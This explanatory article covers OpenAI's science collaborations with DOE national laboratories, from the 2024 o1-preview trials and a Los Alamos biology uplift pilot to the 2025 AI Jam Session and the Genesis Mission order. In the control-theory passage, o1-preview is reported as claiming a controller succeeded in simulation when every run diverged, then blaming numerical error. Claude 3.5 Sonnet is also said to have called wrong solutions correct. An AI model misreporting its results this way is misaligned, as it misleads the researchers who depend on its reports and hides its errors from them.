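# OpenAI's science work with the US Department of Energy: the 2025 AI Jam Session and the Genesis Mission

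## The national laboratories and their first tests of OpenAI's models in 2024

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds much of the country's basic science and energy research and oversees its nuclear weapons stockpile. Contractors run most of the department's 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Others, such as Argonne near Chicago, do mostly civilian science. Since 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has worked with these laboratories on using its AI models in research. The work began with a few small trials and expanded in February 2025 with the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, a one-day event for more than a thousand scientists. It is now part of a federal programme called the Genesis Mission.

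OpenAI wanted hard problems and people who could tell a right answer from a plausible one. The company wrote in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that its science work depends on domain experts, scientific facilities and testing "in the environments where science actually happens". The transcripts are also useful to the AI companies taking part in the AI Jam, which may train and test models on the reviewed record under the terms published by Argonne National Laboratory (2025). The laboratories wanted to try new models early, and a White House executive order of October 2023 had instructed them to help evaluate the most advanced models, including what those models could do in biology. Their first joint project with OpenAI was to cover a voice system that the company had not yet released.

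Much of the early testing concerned reasoning models, which were then new. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Before these models, developers had improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. According to *EAIRA* (Cappello, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Argonne, OpenAI trained o1-preview on chains of intermediate steps using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The model then produces such a chain internally each time someone asks it a question. OpenAI has long since replaced o1-preview, so the scores below do not reflect its current models.

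OpenAI later listed the dates of its contacts with the laboratories in *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*. The first entries are a biology project at Los Alamos on 10 July 2024 and a Los Alamos report on o1-preview on 16 October. Researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited OpenAI on 30 October, and OpenAI staff went to Livermore on 6 December to see the National Ignition Facility, where physicists first achieved fusion ignition. The list omits a session that Argonne held on 1 November. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would put o1 or a related model on Venado, an Nvidia supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three NNSA laboratories to share. It also promised to support their nuclear security work, with case-by-case review of uses and advice on safety from OpenAI researchers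 who hold security clearances.

### The biology project at Los Alamos

For the July 2024 safety project, OpenAI (2024) planned to give GPT-4o, a model that could take in speech and images as well as text, to experts and novices in a working biology laboratory. The aim was to measure how much more of a task people completed, and how much more accurately, with the model's help, a difference researchers call "uplift". The candidate tasks were putting foreign genetic material into a host organism, growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge. These routine tasks were harmless in themselves but stood in for steps that a person making a biological weapon would have to master.

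Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) reported that in earlier tests GPT-4 had given people "a mild uplift" in finding information relevant to biological threats, but those tests involved only written tasks. Someone can know that a sample has to go through a mass spectrometer without being able to prepare it properly. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), the partnership's first experiment would have AI help someone with little skill in molecular biology carry out basic tasks.

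The experiment changed before its results came out seventeen months later. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and split them at random into two groups of five. Both groups had the internet, and one also had o1, the full version of the model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. Everyone got the same reagents and had to insert a ring of DNA carrying the gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria, switch the gene on and prepare a sample for mass spectrometry. The work took three days, and each person could try twice.

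| Outcome | Internet only | o1 plus internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry then confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

After two attempts, the groups differ by one person in either of the last two rows. The first-attempt gap looks larger, but with four finishers among ten people, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot and say it was too small for statistical significance. They also point out a second weakness, that an expert helped anyone who got stuck. This kept people moving through the protocol, but it also helped the control group finish, and when most of the control group can finish a task, there is little room for uplift to appear.

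The project was originally meant to study voice and video features, but these were dropped at the design stage. Volunteers found them distracting and went back to text. The multimodal version of ChatGPT also kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, though participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. The published comparison therefore tests only written advice given to novices, and it has no expert group. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a July newsletter item, had said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", but ten participants are too few to support that claim. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, still described the project as a study of multimodal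 systems.

### The o1-preview study

The second Los Alamos trial was unplanned and had no control group. Staff from the laboratory were at a research meeting at the University of Michigan when OpenAI released o1-preview, and the participants set aside their agenda to focus on the new model. In *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) report that the day after the release they asked almost twenty researchers, most of them in mid-career, to choose a meaningful technical problem and get as far as they could with the model. Results were due five and a half days later, and most people spent three working days on the task. They took on 16 challenges, including fusion targets, sensor placement in power grids, protein design and a question about colour that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had left open in 1920.

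Participants then answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5, rating the novelty of the model's contribution, its effect on productivity, the quality of the solution, the model's strength as a colleague and the importance of having access to it. Each score had a written definition. For solution quality, a 3 ("acceptable") meant that the solution addressed some of the challenges with possible gaps, and a 4 ("strong") meant that it addressed most of the key ones. On the colleague scale, 1 meant a high-school student or lower and 5 meant a postdoctoral researcher.

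Participants rated the solution acceptable or better in 80% of the 16 projects (about 13) and strong or better in 40% (about six), so one changed rating would move either figure by about six points. They generally judged the novelty to be modest. Most placed the model at the level of a master's or PhD student, and one at the level of a postdoc. All but one called access important or essential, but they were asked to count "the improvements expected over the next few years", so their answers are partly a forecast.

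The clearest success was in mathematics. A researcher needed the expected value of a complicated expression in random, mutually perpendicular vectors on the surface of a sphere in *n* dimensions to complete a proof in a recent paper. Symmetry helps solve problems like this. For example, if a single random vector has length 1 and coordinates u₁ to uₙ, every squared coordinate has the same expected value because no direction is special. The squares add up to 1, so that value is 1/n. Flipping the sign of one coordinate doesn't change the distribution, so the expected product of two different coordinates is zero. The researcher's expression was much harder, but o1-preview used the same kind of argument, solved the whole problem at the first attempt and checked its own intermediate results. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed some of the steps after several hints but never reached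 the full solution on their own.

In another of the study's projects, o1-preview took two or three minutes to translate an old scientific program, written to run one step at a time on an ordinary processor, into code for a graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations at once. The new version gave the same answer 240 times faster, mostly because of the hardware. The model's contribution was to speed up a tedious rewrite. The gain was smaller on a more complex routine, where a line-by-line translation does not use the GPU well.

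The failure that Pruet and colleagues document most fully came from control theory. The researcher asked for a controller, a rule that reads the state of a system and pushes it back towards zero. In its simplest form such a system obeys an equation like

dx/dt = ax + b(t)u,

where x is the state, a is positive (so that x runs away if left alone), u is the push and b(t) is an unknown factor that changes over time and can switch sign. When b(t) is negative, a push meant to steady the system drives it further off. The usual way to prove stability is to take a quantity such as V = x²/2 and show that it always shrinks. Here dV/dt = ax² + b(t)xu, and whenever b(t) passes through zero the second term vanishes and V grows whatever the controller does. A working solution has to bring x down on average, which takes a different kind of design. The problem had stayed open until 2012, when the researcher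 solved it during a PhD.

o1-preview proposed a "Nussbaum gain", a feedback strength that swings between positive and negative until it reaches the sign that works. The technique is used for systems whose control direction is unknown but fixed. Here b(t) = cos(10t), so the direction keeps changing, and the system overshot by more and more. The model's proof contained an error in the step labelled "Key insight".

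The researcher then asked o1-preview to test its ideas in simulation, with 100 random starting points per controller. The model reported that its first ten designs failed but that another succeeded from all 100 starting points. The researcher ran the code, and every trajectory diverged. When told of this, the model attributed the failure to numerical error and produced a more precise version, which failed in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reported that wrong solutions were correct, but GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model, had reported that none of its ten controllers worked.

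These cases differ in how easily a person could check the answer. A researcher in the quantum algorithms project found that one piece of algebra took about an hour instead of a day, including checking, and that the gain seemed to depend on being able to check quickly. In the fusion project, the model's rationale for one choice of material was that higher X-ray emission would reduce early heating of the fuel, but higher emission would increase that heating. The researcher, who knew the field but was not an expert in it, warned that such errors were "just wrong enough to be able to miss".

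Pruet and colleagues write that the study was never meant to be "rigorous or statistically defensible", and that they drew up the scales without help from experts in survey design. Some of their conclusions are stronger than that caveat warrants. They report that nearly all participants found their productivity significantly enhanced, yet the combustion researcher saw minimal improvement and the one working on turbulence forecasts found o1-preview slower than its predecessor. The report is an unusually candid, quick record of what capable people thought of a new tool in its first week, and its detailed accounts of failures are more useful than its averages.

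### Argonne's session of 1 November 2024

Argonne studied the same question more systematically. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for evaluating AI models as research assistants that combines four techniques. Multiple-choice questions test what a model knows, and open questions test how it reasons. In a "lab-style experiment", a scientist and an AI specialist spend hours taking several models through one unpublished research problem. A "field-style experiment" collects the conversations that a large number of researchers have with a model during their own work and analyses them in bulk.

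The models' shortcomings were clearest in the lab-style work. In one experiment on quantum entanglement, a physicist used o1-preview through Argo, which Argonne National Laboratory describes as the first secure internal generative AI platform at a national laboratory. The model's responses showed a good understanding of the problem, and GPT-4o found relevant papers that the physicist had not known. But o1-preview failed to suggest a direction for the research, and the physicist supplied one. In another experiment, on air flow close to the speed of sound, none of four older models proposed the technique the problem called for until the scientist named it.

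The field-style trial, held on 1 November 2024, produced 180 conversations, of which Cappello and colleagues analysed 125. Of the researchers, 82% called such models very important or critical to their work, 59% saw a clear gain in productivity, 50% rated the solutions strong or exceptional, and 21% saw notable novelty. (The labels for productivity and solution strength appear to be swapped somewhere in the paper, so the 59% and 50% figures may be reversed.) As at Los Alamos, ratings were high for usefulness, middling for the solutions and low for new ideas.

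That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both sets of figures come from people who chose to take part, picked their own problems and marked the answers themselves. Volunteers probably expect more of a new model than colleagues who don't take part, so the 82% should not be read as the opinion of Argonne's scientists in general. The choice of problem can also raise or lower the score. Someone who brings a coding task has a fair idea of what a language model does well, whereas the control theorist at Los Alamos brought a problem whose published solution the model had supposedly never seen, and the fusion researcher deliberately picked an obscure type of target. Without a shared set of problems, nobody can say whether Argonne's 50% for strong solutions, against 40% at Los Alamos, reflects better answers, easier questions or more lenient marking.

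Productivity is hard to self-rate because researchers have to guess how long the work would have taken without the model. The researcher on the Schrödinger project put the work at two days with o1-preview and two weeks without it. That may well be right, but the two weeks are a guess. Quality ratings depend on the rater catching the mistakes, and the fusion case shows how a competent person could miss them.

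To avoid relying on human markers, Cappello and colleagues had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, score the transcripts against 29 criteria. An automatic judge can score thousands of conversations and has no personal stake in whether the session was worthwhile, but it also needs calibrating. When the Argonne team later used an AI judge on the far larger AI Jam collection, the average score was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 and about 8.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The first is a little below the middle of its scale, while the second is nearly four-fifths of the way up. Changing the judge model barely affected the result, so the difference probably came from the scale or the wording of the criteria. Presenting those scores in September 2025, Cappello called field-style experiments "just nascent" and said the team still had to work out what to score.

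## The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session of February 2025

On 28 February 2025, four months after Argonne's session, nine national laboratories held a much larger version of it. The hosts were Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Scientists brought problems from their own research and spent the day working on them with reasoning models from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Argonne described the event as the first in a series and its results as a "first-pass proxy" for what such models might do for science.

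### How the day ran

Participants had to be DOE laboratory staff who had used generative AI before, knew a technical field in depth and had research questions ready. The questions could not depend on confidential or sensitive information. The rule was sensible because private companies would see the record, but it limits what could be learned from the AI Jam about national security work, one of its stated subjects.

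OpenAI held two 45-minute webinars for participants, on 6 and 20 February, which covered how to structure a research question for the models. Anthropic gave one training session, on 25 February, the same week it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model participants would use.

Berkeley Lab's full timetable (2025) began with a welcome at 9:00, followed by fifteen minutes of instructions from OpenAI. Participants worked with the models for five and a half hours, from 9:30 to noon and, after lunch, from 1:00 to 4:00. They spent the last hour writing up their analysis. They could work in teams of up to three, partly so that nobody got stuck. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host 'jam session' to test AI models*, participants recorded their inputs, the outputs, their results and a general analysis of the models' performance.

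Under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), this record then went through several rounds of review. Participants decided what to submit. Laboratory leaders checked the combined collection for sensitive material, including items that might be harmless alone but revealing together. Each AI company reviewed the sessions that used its technology and flagged anything it thought should be removed. The rules forbid sharing the data beyond the participants, the laboratories and the AI companies in this or later sessions. Each company therefore had a say in which evidence about its own product was kept, and outside researchers cannot check whether this affected the collection.

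At Brookhaven, the OpenAI models included o3-mini-high, a setting of o3-mini that reasons for longer, and o1 pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power per answer. *It's Time to Jam*, an article by Plata and Yazak for the laboratory, adds that Anthropic offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet to "several labs". The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic* described it as a "hybrid" model, which could either reply quickly or reason at length first.

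Anthropic also took part in the event, but OpenAI did not mention it in its same-day announcement, *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), or in its later summary. The U.S. Department of Energy's press statement, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), also mentioned only OpenAI. Both companies appear in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025), in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) and in the accounts from Berkeley, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge. Anthropic announced its participation without mentioning OpenAI.

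### Attendance and prompts

Reported attendance rose after the event. On the day, DOE and OpenAI both put attendance at more than 1,000, while The Hill reported nearly 1,000. OpenAI later raised its figure to about 1,500, which Berkeley Lab also uses, and Plata and Yazak give more than 1,600. The first figures were probably estimates based on the event's name.

Four laboratories published their own counts: about 200 people at Berkeley, nearly 250 at Los Alamos (almost 50 of them from Sandia), more than 120 at Brookhaven and more than 100 at Pacific Northwest, or roughly 670 in all. To bring the total to 1,500, the other five hosts would have needed an average of about 165 people each, and to bring it to 1,600, about 185. Both averages are plausible. Not everyone was a scientist, since the Los Alamos group included people from documentation and support services.

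OpenAI also counted more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts, or about five prompts per question. With 1,500 participants, that is about 13 prompts per person, or one every 25 minutes over five and a half hours. People sharing a laptop would have seen more prompts than that, and it is unclear whether the totals include the use of Claude.

Five prompts on average is not many for a research problem. In the first three of Argonne's lab-style experiments, Cappello and colleagues used about 100 prompts on three problems over some 20 hours, spread across ten models. But the average may include a few long, serious attempts among many quick ones, and at least one scientist at Brookhaven spent the whole day on a single task.

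### What the scientists found

That scientist was Paul Baity, who had picked a difficult problem with a checkable answer. He wanted to extend G4CMP, an open-source program that simulates how vibrations and electric charges move through silicon and other materials. He was adding a type of quasiparticle, a disturbance in a material that physicists can treat as a particle, and it had to interact with phonons, the smallest packets of vibration. The model quickly wrote the files that define the particle, but got the spin wrong. It could not identify which of the program's other files should use the new definitions, so Baity had to point it to them. Fixing errors took "essentially the rest of the day", but he ended up with code that modelled the interaction. In Plata and Yazak's article, he concluded that the model is useful for bare-bones code and small bugs, but that for moderately complex work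 the prompting probably takes as much time as it saves.

Chuntian Cao and Deyu Lu, also at Brookhaven, tried an unsolved problem about how water scatters X-rays. A standard calculation adds up the waves scattered by each atom:

F(q) = Σ fⱼ(q) exp(iq·rⱼ),

where rⱼ is the position of atom j, q depends on the scattering angle, and the form factor fⱼ describes the atom's cloud of electrons as if the atom were isolated. In a real water molecule, bonding shifts the electrons. Cao wanted to know whether adding information about where the electrons sit would bring the simulation closer to experiment. The model produced form factors that matched the values in databases and explained the general procedure, but it did not solve the new part, on which few studies exist. Cao found the result unsurprising for such a hard problem and said she might bring coding questions to another AI Jam.

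Milinda Abeykoon, the lead scientist on one of Brookhaven's X-ray beamlines, wrote a script with the models' help that uses diffraction measurements at a few detector distances to estimate the pattern at others. When X-rays scatter off a powdered sample at an angle 2θ, they form a ring on a flat detector with radius L tan 2θ, where L is the distance from the sample. The beamline's detector can sit anywhere from 200 to 3,500 millimetres away, so the same ring can be 17.5 times wider at one end of the range than at the other. Up close, the detector catches a wide range of angles, but the peaks are squeezed together. Moving it back separates the peaks but catches fewer of them. The eventual goal was to simulate a pattern that covers a wide range of angles and still separates the peaks. The first results looked promising, but the script still needed testing on synthetic and real data to check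 whether the extra detail was real. Some of the beamline teams have since started planning new diffraction software based on their experience that day.

Their colleagues had similarly mixed results. Kuan-Chieh Hsu asked for new solutions to a computing performance problem without giving the model any data. It didn't provide them, but he thought it did "super well" at collecting and summarising information. Dean Hidas gave the models increasingly hard mathematics problems and found that they could save a lot of time on some tasks but couldn't yet handle the harder ones. At the laboratory's electron microscopy centre, Liguo Wang's group got suggestions it hadn't considered, but the models lacked information about some of the publications it asked about.

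At Los Alamos, the applied mathematician Russell Bent modeled the flow of natural gas through pipelines. An AI model correctly identified many of the mathematical formulations in the literature, then wrote code that he could add directly to his existing software. Bent had built pipeline models before and planned to compare the results with his own. The lab did not publish the comparison, but his opinion deserves more weight than most because he could check the code against his earlier work. Kipton Barros, a physicist at the lab, valued AI models for learning about unfamiliar fields but still worried about their reliability. The 2024 fusion project had already shown the problem with using unreliable models in unfamiliar fields.

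The most positive reviews came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Bob Runkle, a division director who had been unimpressed by earlier AI tools, was stunned by the quality of the models' output. He leapt up to show a colleague his result and left with examples for his team. The chemist Nancy Washton said that she could do "five times as much" with AI. The laboratory did not describe Runkle's problem or how Washton arrived at her figure, so the reviews are good evidence of enthusiasm but little else. Idaho, Livermore and Princeton do not seem to have published accounts of their sessions.

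The models did best at small, well-defined tasks and at summarising published work. They struggled when a task depended on the structure of a large program or went beyond what had been published. The sample is tiny, however, and the laboratories' communications staff chose whom to quote. Brookhaven's article is more useful than the others, mainly because it covers the failures in detail.

### The officials' claims

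Energy Secretary Chris Wright and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, visited the session at Oak Ridge. Wright said, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." According to OpenAI, Brockman hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective" in the coming years.

Brockman's figures would require AI to speed up much more than coding. If a scientist spends 30% of the working week writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, output rises by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, because the remaining work takes as long as before. A tenfold gain in speed would require AI to remove 90% of the time research takes, including experiments, meetings and checking, and a hundredfold gain would require 99%. AI may have saved Baity no time on his coding task. Brockman was talking about future models and could have meant better ideas as well as faster work, so the AI Jam does not refute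 his claim, but it does not support it either.

### What the AI Jam could measure

Like the 2024 trials, the AI Jam relied on volunteers who chose their own problems and judged the answers themselves. Having ten times as many volunteers reduces the random error in the averages but not the bias. To find out how much time the models saved, the organisers would have needed some scientists to attempt the same problems without AI.

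The event was also not a fair comparison of the two companies. OpenAI had given two webinars, had a slot on the agenda and sent staff to help at Brookhaven, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only a few days old. Argonne's rules also prohibit linking results to a particular model in outside publications unless all the AI companies agree in each case.

Because the session was so large, it produced a varied set of four thousand real questions, from soil microbes to power grids, which show what scientists want from these models and where the same failures recur. Oak Ridge National Laboratory hoped to use the sessions as groundwork for benchmark problems. That would be a good use of them, but it depends on how carefully participants annotated their work. Cappello and colleagues concluded from Argonne's November session that a handful of overall ratings cannot show where a model is weak. They suggested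 noting the skill each prompt requires and scoring each response, but thought this practical only in specially organised sessions. The AI Jam was such a session, yet its published rules called for prompts, outputs, observations and notes, and did not mention scores for individual responses.

### The follow-up report and the nuclear energy workshop

On the day of the event, OpenAI promised a follow-up report on the findings, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory repeated the promise in March. The laboratories planned to review their own results, combine them across all nine sites and pass the feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a public report. The closest thing to overall results is the pair of AI-judge averages that Cappello presented in September 2025. Argonne's rules require the laboratories and the companies to review, within a set period, any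 publication that draws on the record, which may have delayed the report. Coverage of OpenAI's December 2025 agreement with DOE, such as *OpenAI and U.S. Department of Energy Formalize AI Collaboration*, still describes the event by how many people attended.

Oak Ridge managed to publish findings from a similar but smaller event. On 1 May 2025 it held a one-day workshop at which 14 teams tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in nuclear energy. It was separate from the AI Jam, though Prasanna Balaprakash, Oak Ridge's director of AI programmes, was involved in both. The report came out four months later. In it, Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models*, list what each team attempted, what worked and what didn't. Five of the 14 give an idea of the range:

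| Problem | What the models contributed | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting damage to materials from sound and strain data | Predictions with an R² of at least 0.90 | Trouble generating Python code; extensive validation still needed |
| Choosing materials for fusion reactors | A ranking of five known candidates | No truly new alloys |
| Keeping energetic alpha particles inside a fusion plasma | Possible strategies and gaps in the experiments | Some incorrect citations |
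| Modelling how plasma affects materials | A solver for diffusion coefficients | One-dimensional models only; a second type of solver failed |
| Raising the power of a pressurised water reactor | A plan for linking several simulations | No working input files |

(R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect.)

No team produced code ready for real use. The biggest obstacle was lack of access, which a better model would not have fixed. The models could not use in-house data or restricted nuclear software, and some of the latest research was behind paywalls. The team planning an AI system for fusion reactors used ChatGPT-4.5 to draft a concept paper in a few hours, but had to assemble its diagram by hand in PowerPoint because the model kept cutting off the image.

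The teams in the report assessed themselves, nobody did the same work without AI for comparison, and many of the successes are plans that no one had yet carried out. Almeldein and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the workshop "validated AI's potential to accelerate nuclear energy research". Still, scientists can use the report to look up tasks similar to their own and see what went wrong, and nothing else public from the AI Jam offers that for so many projects.

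### Later events and newer models

The laboratories had planned more AI Jams with models from other companies, but there is no record of a second one. Google held a two-day hackathon for about 50 people in June 2025, where researchers from several DOE laboratories tried its Gemini models, according to CleanTechnica's *NREL & Google Host Artificial Intelligence Hackathon* (2025). The closest successor was a training clinic across eight DOE sites in July 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic on an industry panel. The clinic covered coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which can inspect files, write code and run it on their own.

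Most of the Livermore participants at that clinic worked on a shared problem, whereas the AI Jam had none. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026) describes how they built tools to find bent, broken or missing struts in X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices, and could compare their results with the known structure. Livermore did not report any scores.

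OpenAI's models have advanced a long way since o3-mini. According to OpenAI's *Event Recap*, Gabriel Manso of MIT FutureTech reported in June 2026 that the GPT-5 series could independently reproduce many difficult scientific papers it had never seen. That October, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three trials of a project on nucleases (enzymes that cut DNA or RNA) and two of three on biosensors in *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that pursue scientific discoveries on their own.

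## The Genesis Mission order and OpenAI's agreement with the Energy Department

On 24 November 2025, nine months after the AI Jam, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which made AI for science a national programme. Under the order, the Secretary of Energy carries out the mission within DOE. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), coordinates it across the government. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former director of IBM Research, leads the work at the department.

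### What the order requires

DOE must build and run an American Science and Security Platform, meant to combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, simulation software, AI models trained for particular sciences, AI agents that explore designs and evaluate results, and equipment for automated experiments. The White House *Fact Sheet* calls it a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In such a loop, an agent might propose an alloy, a simulation would estimate its strength, a robotic laboratory would make and test a sample, and the agent would use the result to make its next proposal.

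Much of the hardware already exists. DOE operates the world's three most powerful publicly benchmarked supercomputers, as Gil told a House committee in his *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025). It is harder to connect machines, data and laboratories that different teams built for different purposes.

The order sets these deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

| Time allowed | Date | DOE's task |
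|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, storage and networks, including those of industry partners |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from outside DOE |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
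| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year, then annually | 24 November 2026 | Report to the President |

Most of these tasks involve identifying, planning or reviewing. Only the 270-day deadline concerns a working system, and DOE is required just to "seek to demonstrate" one, if money is available. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, noted that the order requires DOE to identify computing resources, not buy new ones.

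The challenges had to span advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Kratsios then had 30 days to expand the list with other agencies. The University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026) reports that DOE announced 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. This was within the 90 days allowed for the two steps together. Lockwood thought the chosen fields implicitly played down basic science, though DOE also promises work on dark matter and particle physics on its *Genesis Mission* website.

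The order requires DOE to report to the President each year on the state of the platform, how well the laboratories have connected to it, who uses it, the research it has produced and what the partnerships with companies have achieved. The report could include what OpenAI contributed, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

The mission's best-known goal, doubling the productivity of American research within a decade, came from DOE and is not in the order. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year (1.072¹⁰ ≈ 2), and tracking that growth requires an agreed measure of productivity. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil, when asked at the hearing how to judge success, suggested computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and adoption by scientists. All four could improve without DOE's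 scientists making discoveries any sooner.

The order commits no money either. On 10 December 2025 DOE announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories, but it had opened some of the competitions for this money in 2024. Part of the money came from a budget law passed that July, which gave DOE $150 million for AI models in science and the NNSA another $115 million for AI. At the hearing Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, welcomed the mission but said the administration's cuts to DOE research would hurt it. The dispute continued a year later, when Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

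### The rules for outside partners

Section 5 of the order directs DOE to work with outside organisations that have advanced AI, data, computing or scientific expertise. These partnerships must protect federal research and "maximize public benefit". The department has to write rules on four subjects to make them possible.

DOE has to draw up standard research agreements, including cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment or knowledge on a defined project. The laboratory may accept payment from the company but may not pay the company. DOE also needs standard terms for sharing data and models, which could save a company from negotiating separately with each laboratory.

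The order requires a policy on inventions that covers ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments, but it does not specify who should get what in those cases. That will be difficult to settle if, for example, a company's model suggests a catalyst, a robotic laboratory at Argonne makes it, and a DOE chemist realises what it is useful for. American patent law recognises only human inventors, so the chemist may have a claim, but the company will probably want a share of the proceeds.

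Outside partners who want to use DOE's datasets, models or computers will have to meet uniform cybersecurity standards and comply with rules on classified information, privacy and exports. DOE must also set procedures for vetting them to "the highest standards". These rules do not guarantee any company access. Soon after the launch, a popular post on X claimed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already obtained "petabytes of proprietary data" from the laboratories. VentureBeat's *What enterprises should know about the White House's new AI Manhattan Project* checked the claim against the order and found no grant of such access and no promise of subsidised computing.

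Unlike the tasks in the table, these four have no deadline, so DOE could sign up partners before writing the rules for working with them. It announced its first agreements 24 days after the order.

### How OpenAI appeared on DOE's list

Neither the order nor the White House fact sheet names a company. The order refers only to groups such as "industry partners". The law firm Orrick advised clients in *Trump Launches AI "Genesis Mission"* (2025) that the order places no obligations on private companies.

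DOE published the names of the corporate collaborators on its website. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025) dates the site to 25 November, the day after the order, and includes OpenAI among those listed. VentureBeat's launch coverage gave the entry as "OpenAI for Government", the name of the company's programme for public-sector customers, and DOE used the same name in a scrolling row of logos. DOE later called the company "OpenAI" in a list of 66 partner organisations, but the change probably means little.

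The list was also a poor guide to which organisations were involved. Scale AI and Hugging Face were on it at the launch but were not among the 24 organisations that signed agreements in December. Anthropic did sign but is missing from the later list, although *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) includes it among the companies that had pledged resources by October 2026.

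### The agreement of 18 December 2025

The December agreements were memorandums of understanding (MOUs), signed statements of intent that leave specific projects for later. In *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), DOE described the signatories as "interested in collaborating". Each had either answered a request for information or already had a project with DOE or its laboratories. They included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the prize organiser XPRIZE, and OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Google and xAI. DOE required anything made for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning not dependent on one supplier's hardware or software design.

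In the same announcement, Kratsios called the agreements "24 new research partnerships". That overstates what an MOU is, and OpenAI's partnership was not new. Eight days earlier, Gil had told Congress about the NNSA's "deep partnership with OpenAI", which had brought one of the company's models into use in classified settings. OpenAI cited the AI Jam and the Venado installation as the basis for the agreement.

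By OpenAI's account, the MOU is a framework for sharing information and technical expertise, coordinating activities and discussing later agreements "as specific projects take shape". The only possible subject it mentions is fusion, where the laboratories have the facilities, modelling tools and data. OpenAI told the White House that day that GPT-5 had recently helped fusion researchers build a simplified model and do months of analysis in days, under expert supervision. Like the savings reported in the 2024 trials, this time saving was reported without a comparison group.

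Neither DOE nor OpenAI appears to have published their MOU, so its exact terms are unknown. Another company's MOU would not establish them, because its terms might differ. Joseph Krause, chief executive of Radical AI, a New York company that uses robots and AI to run experiments, told FedScoop that his company "went back and forth" with DOE to customise its own. FedScoop's article, *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*, also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying OpenAI wanted to "deepen our collaboration with the national labs".

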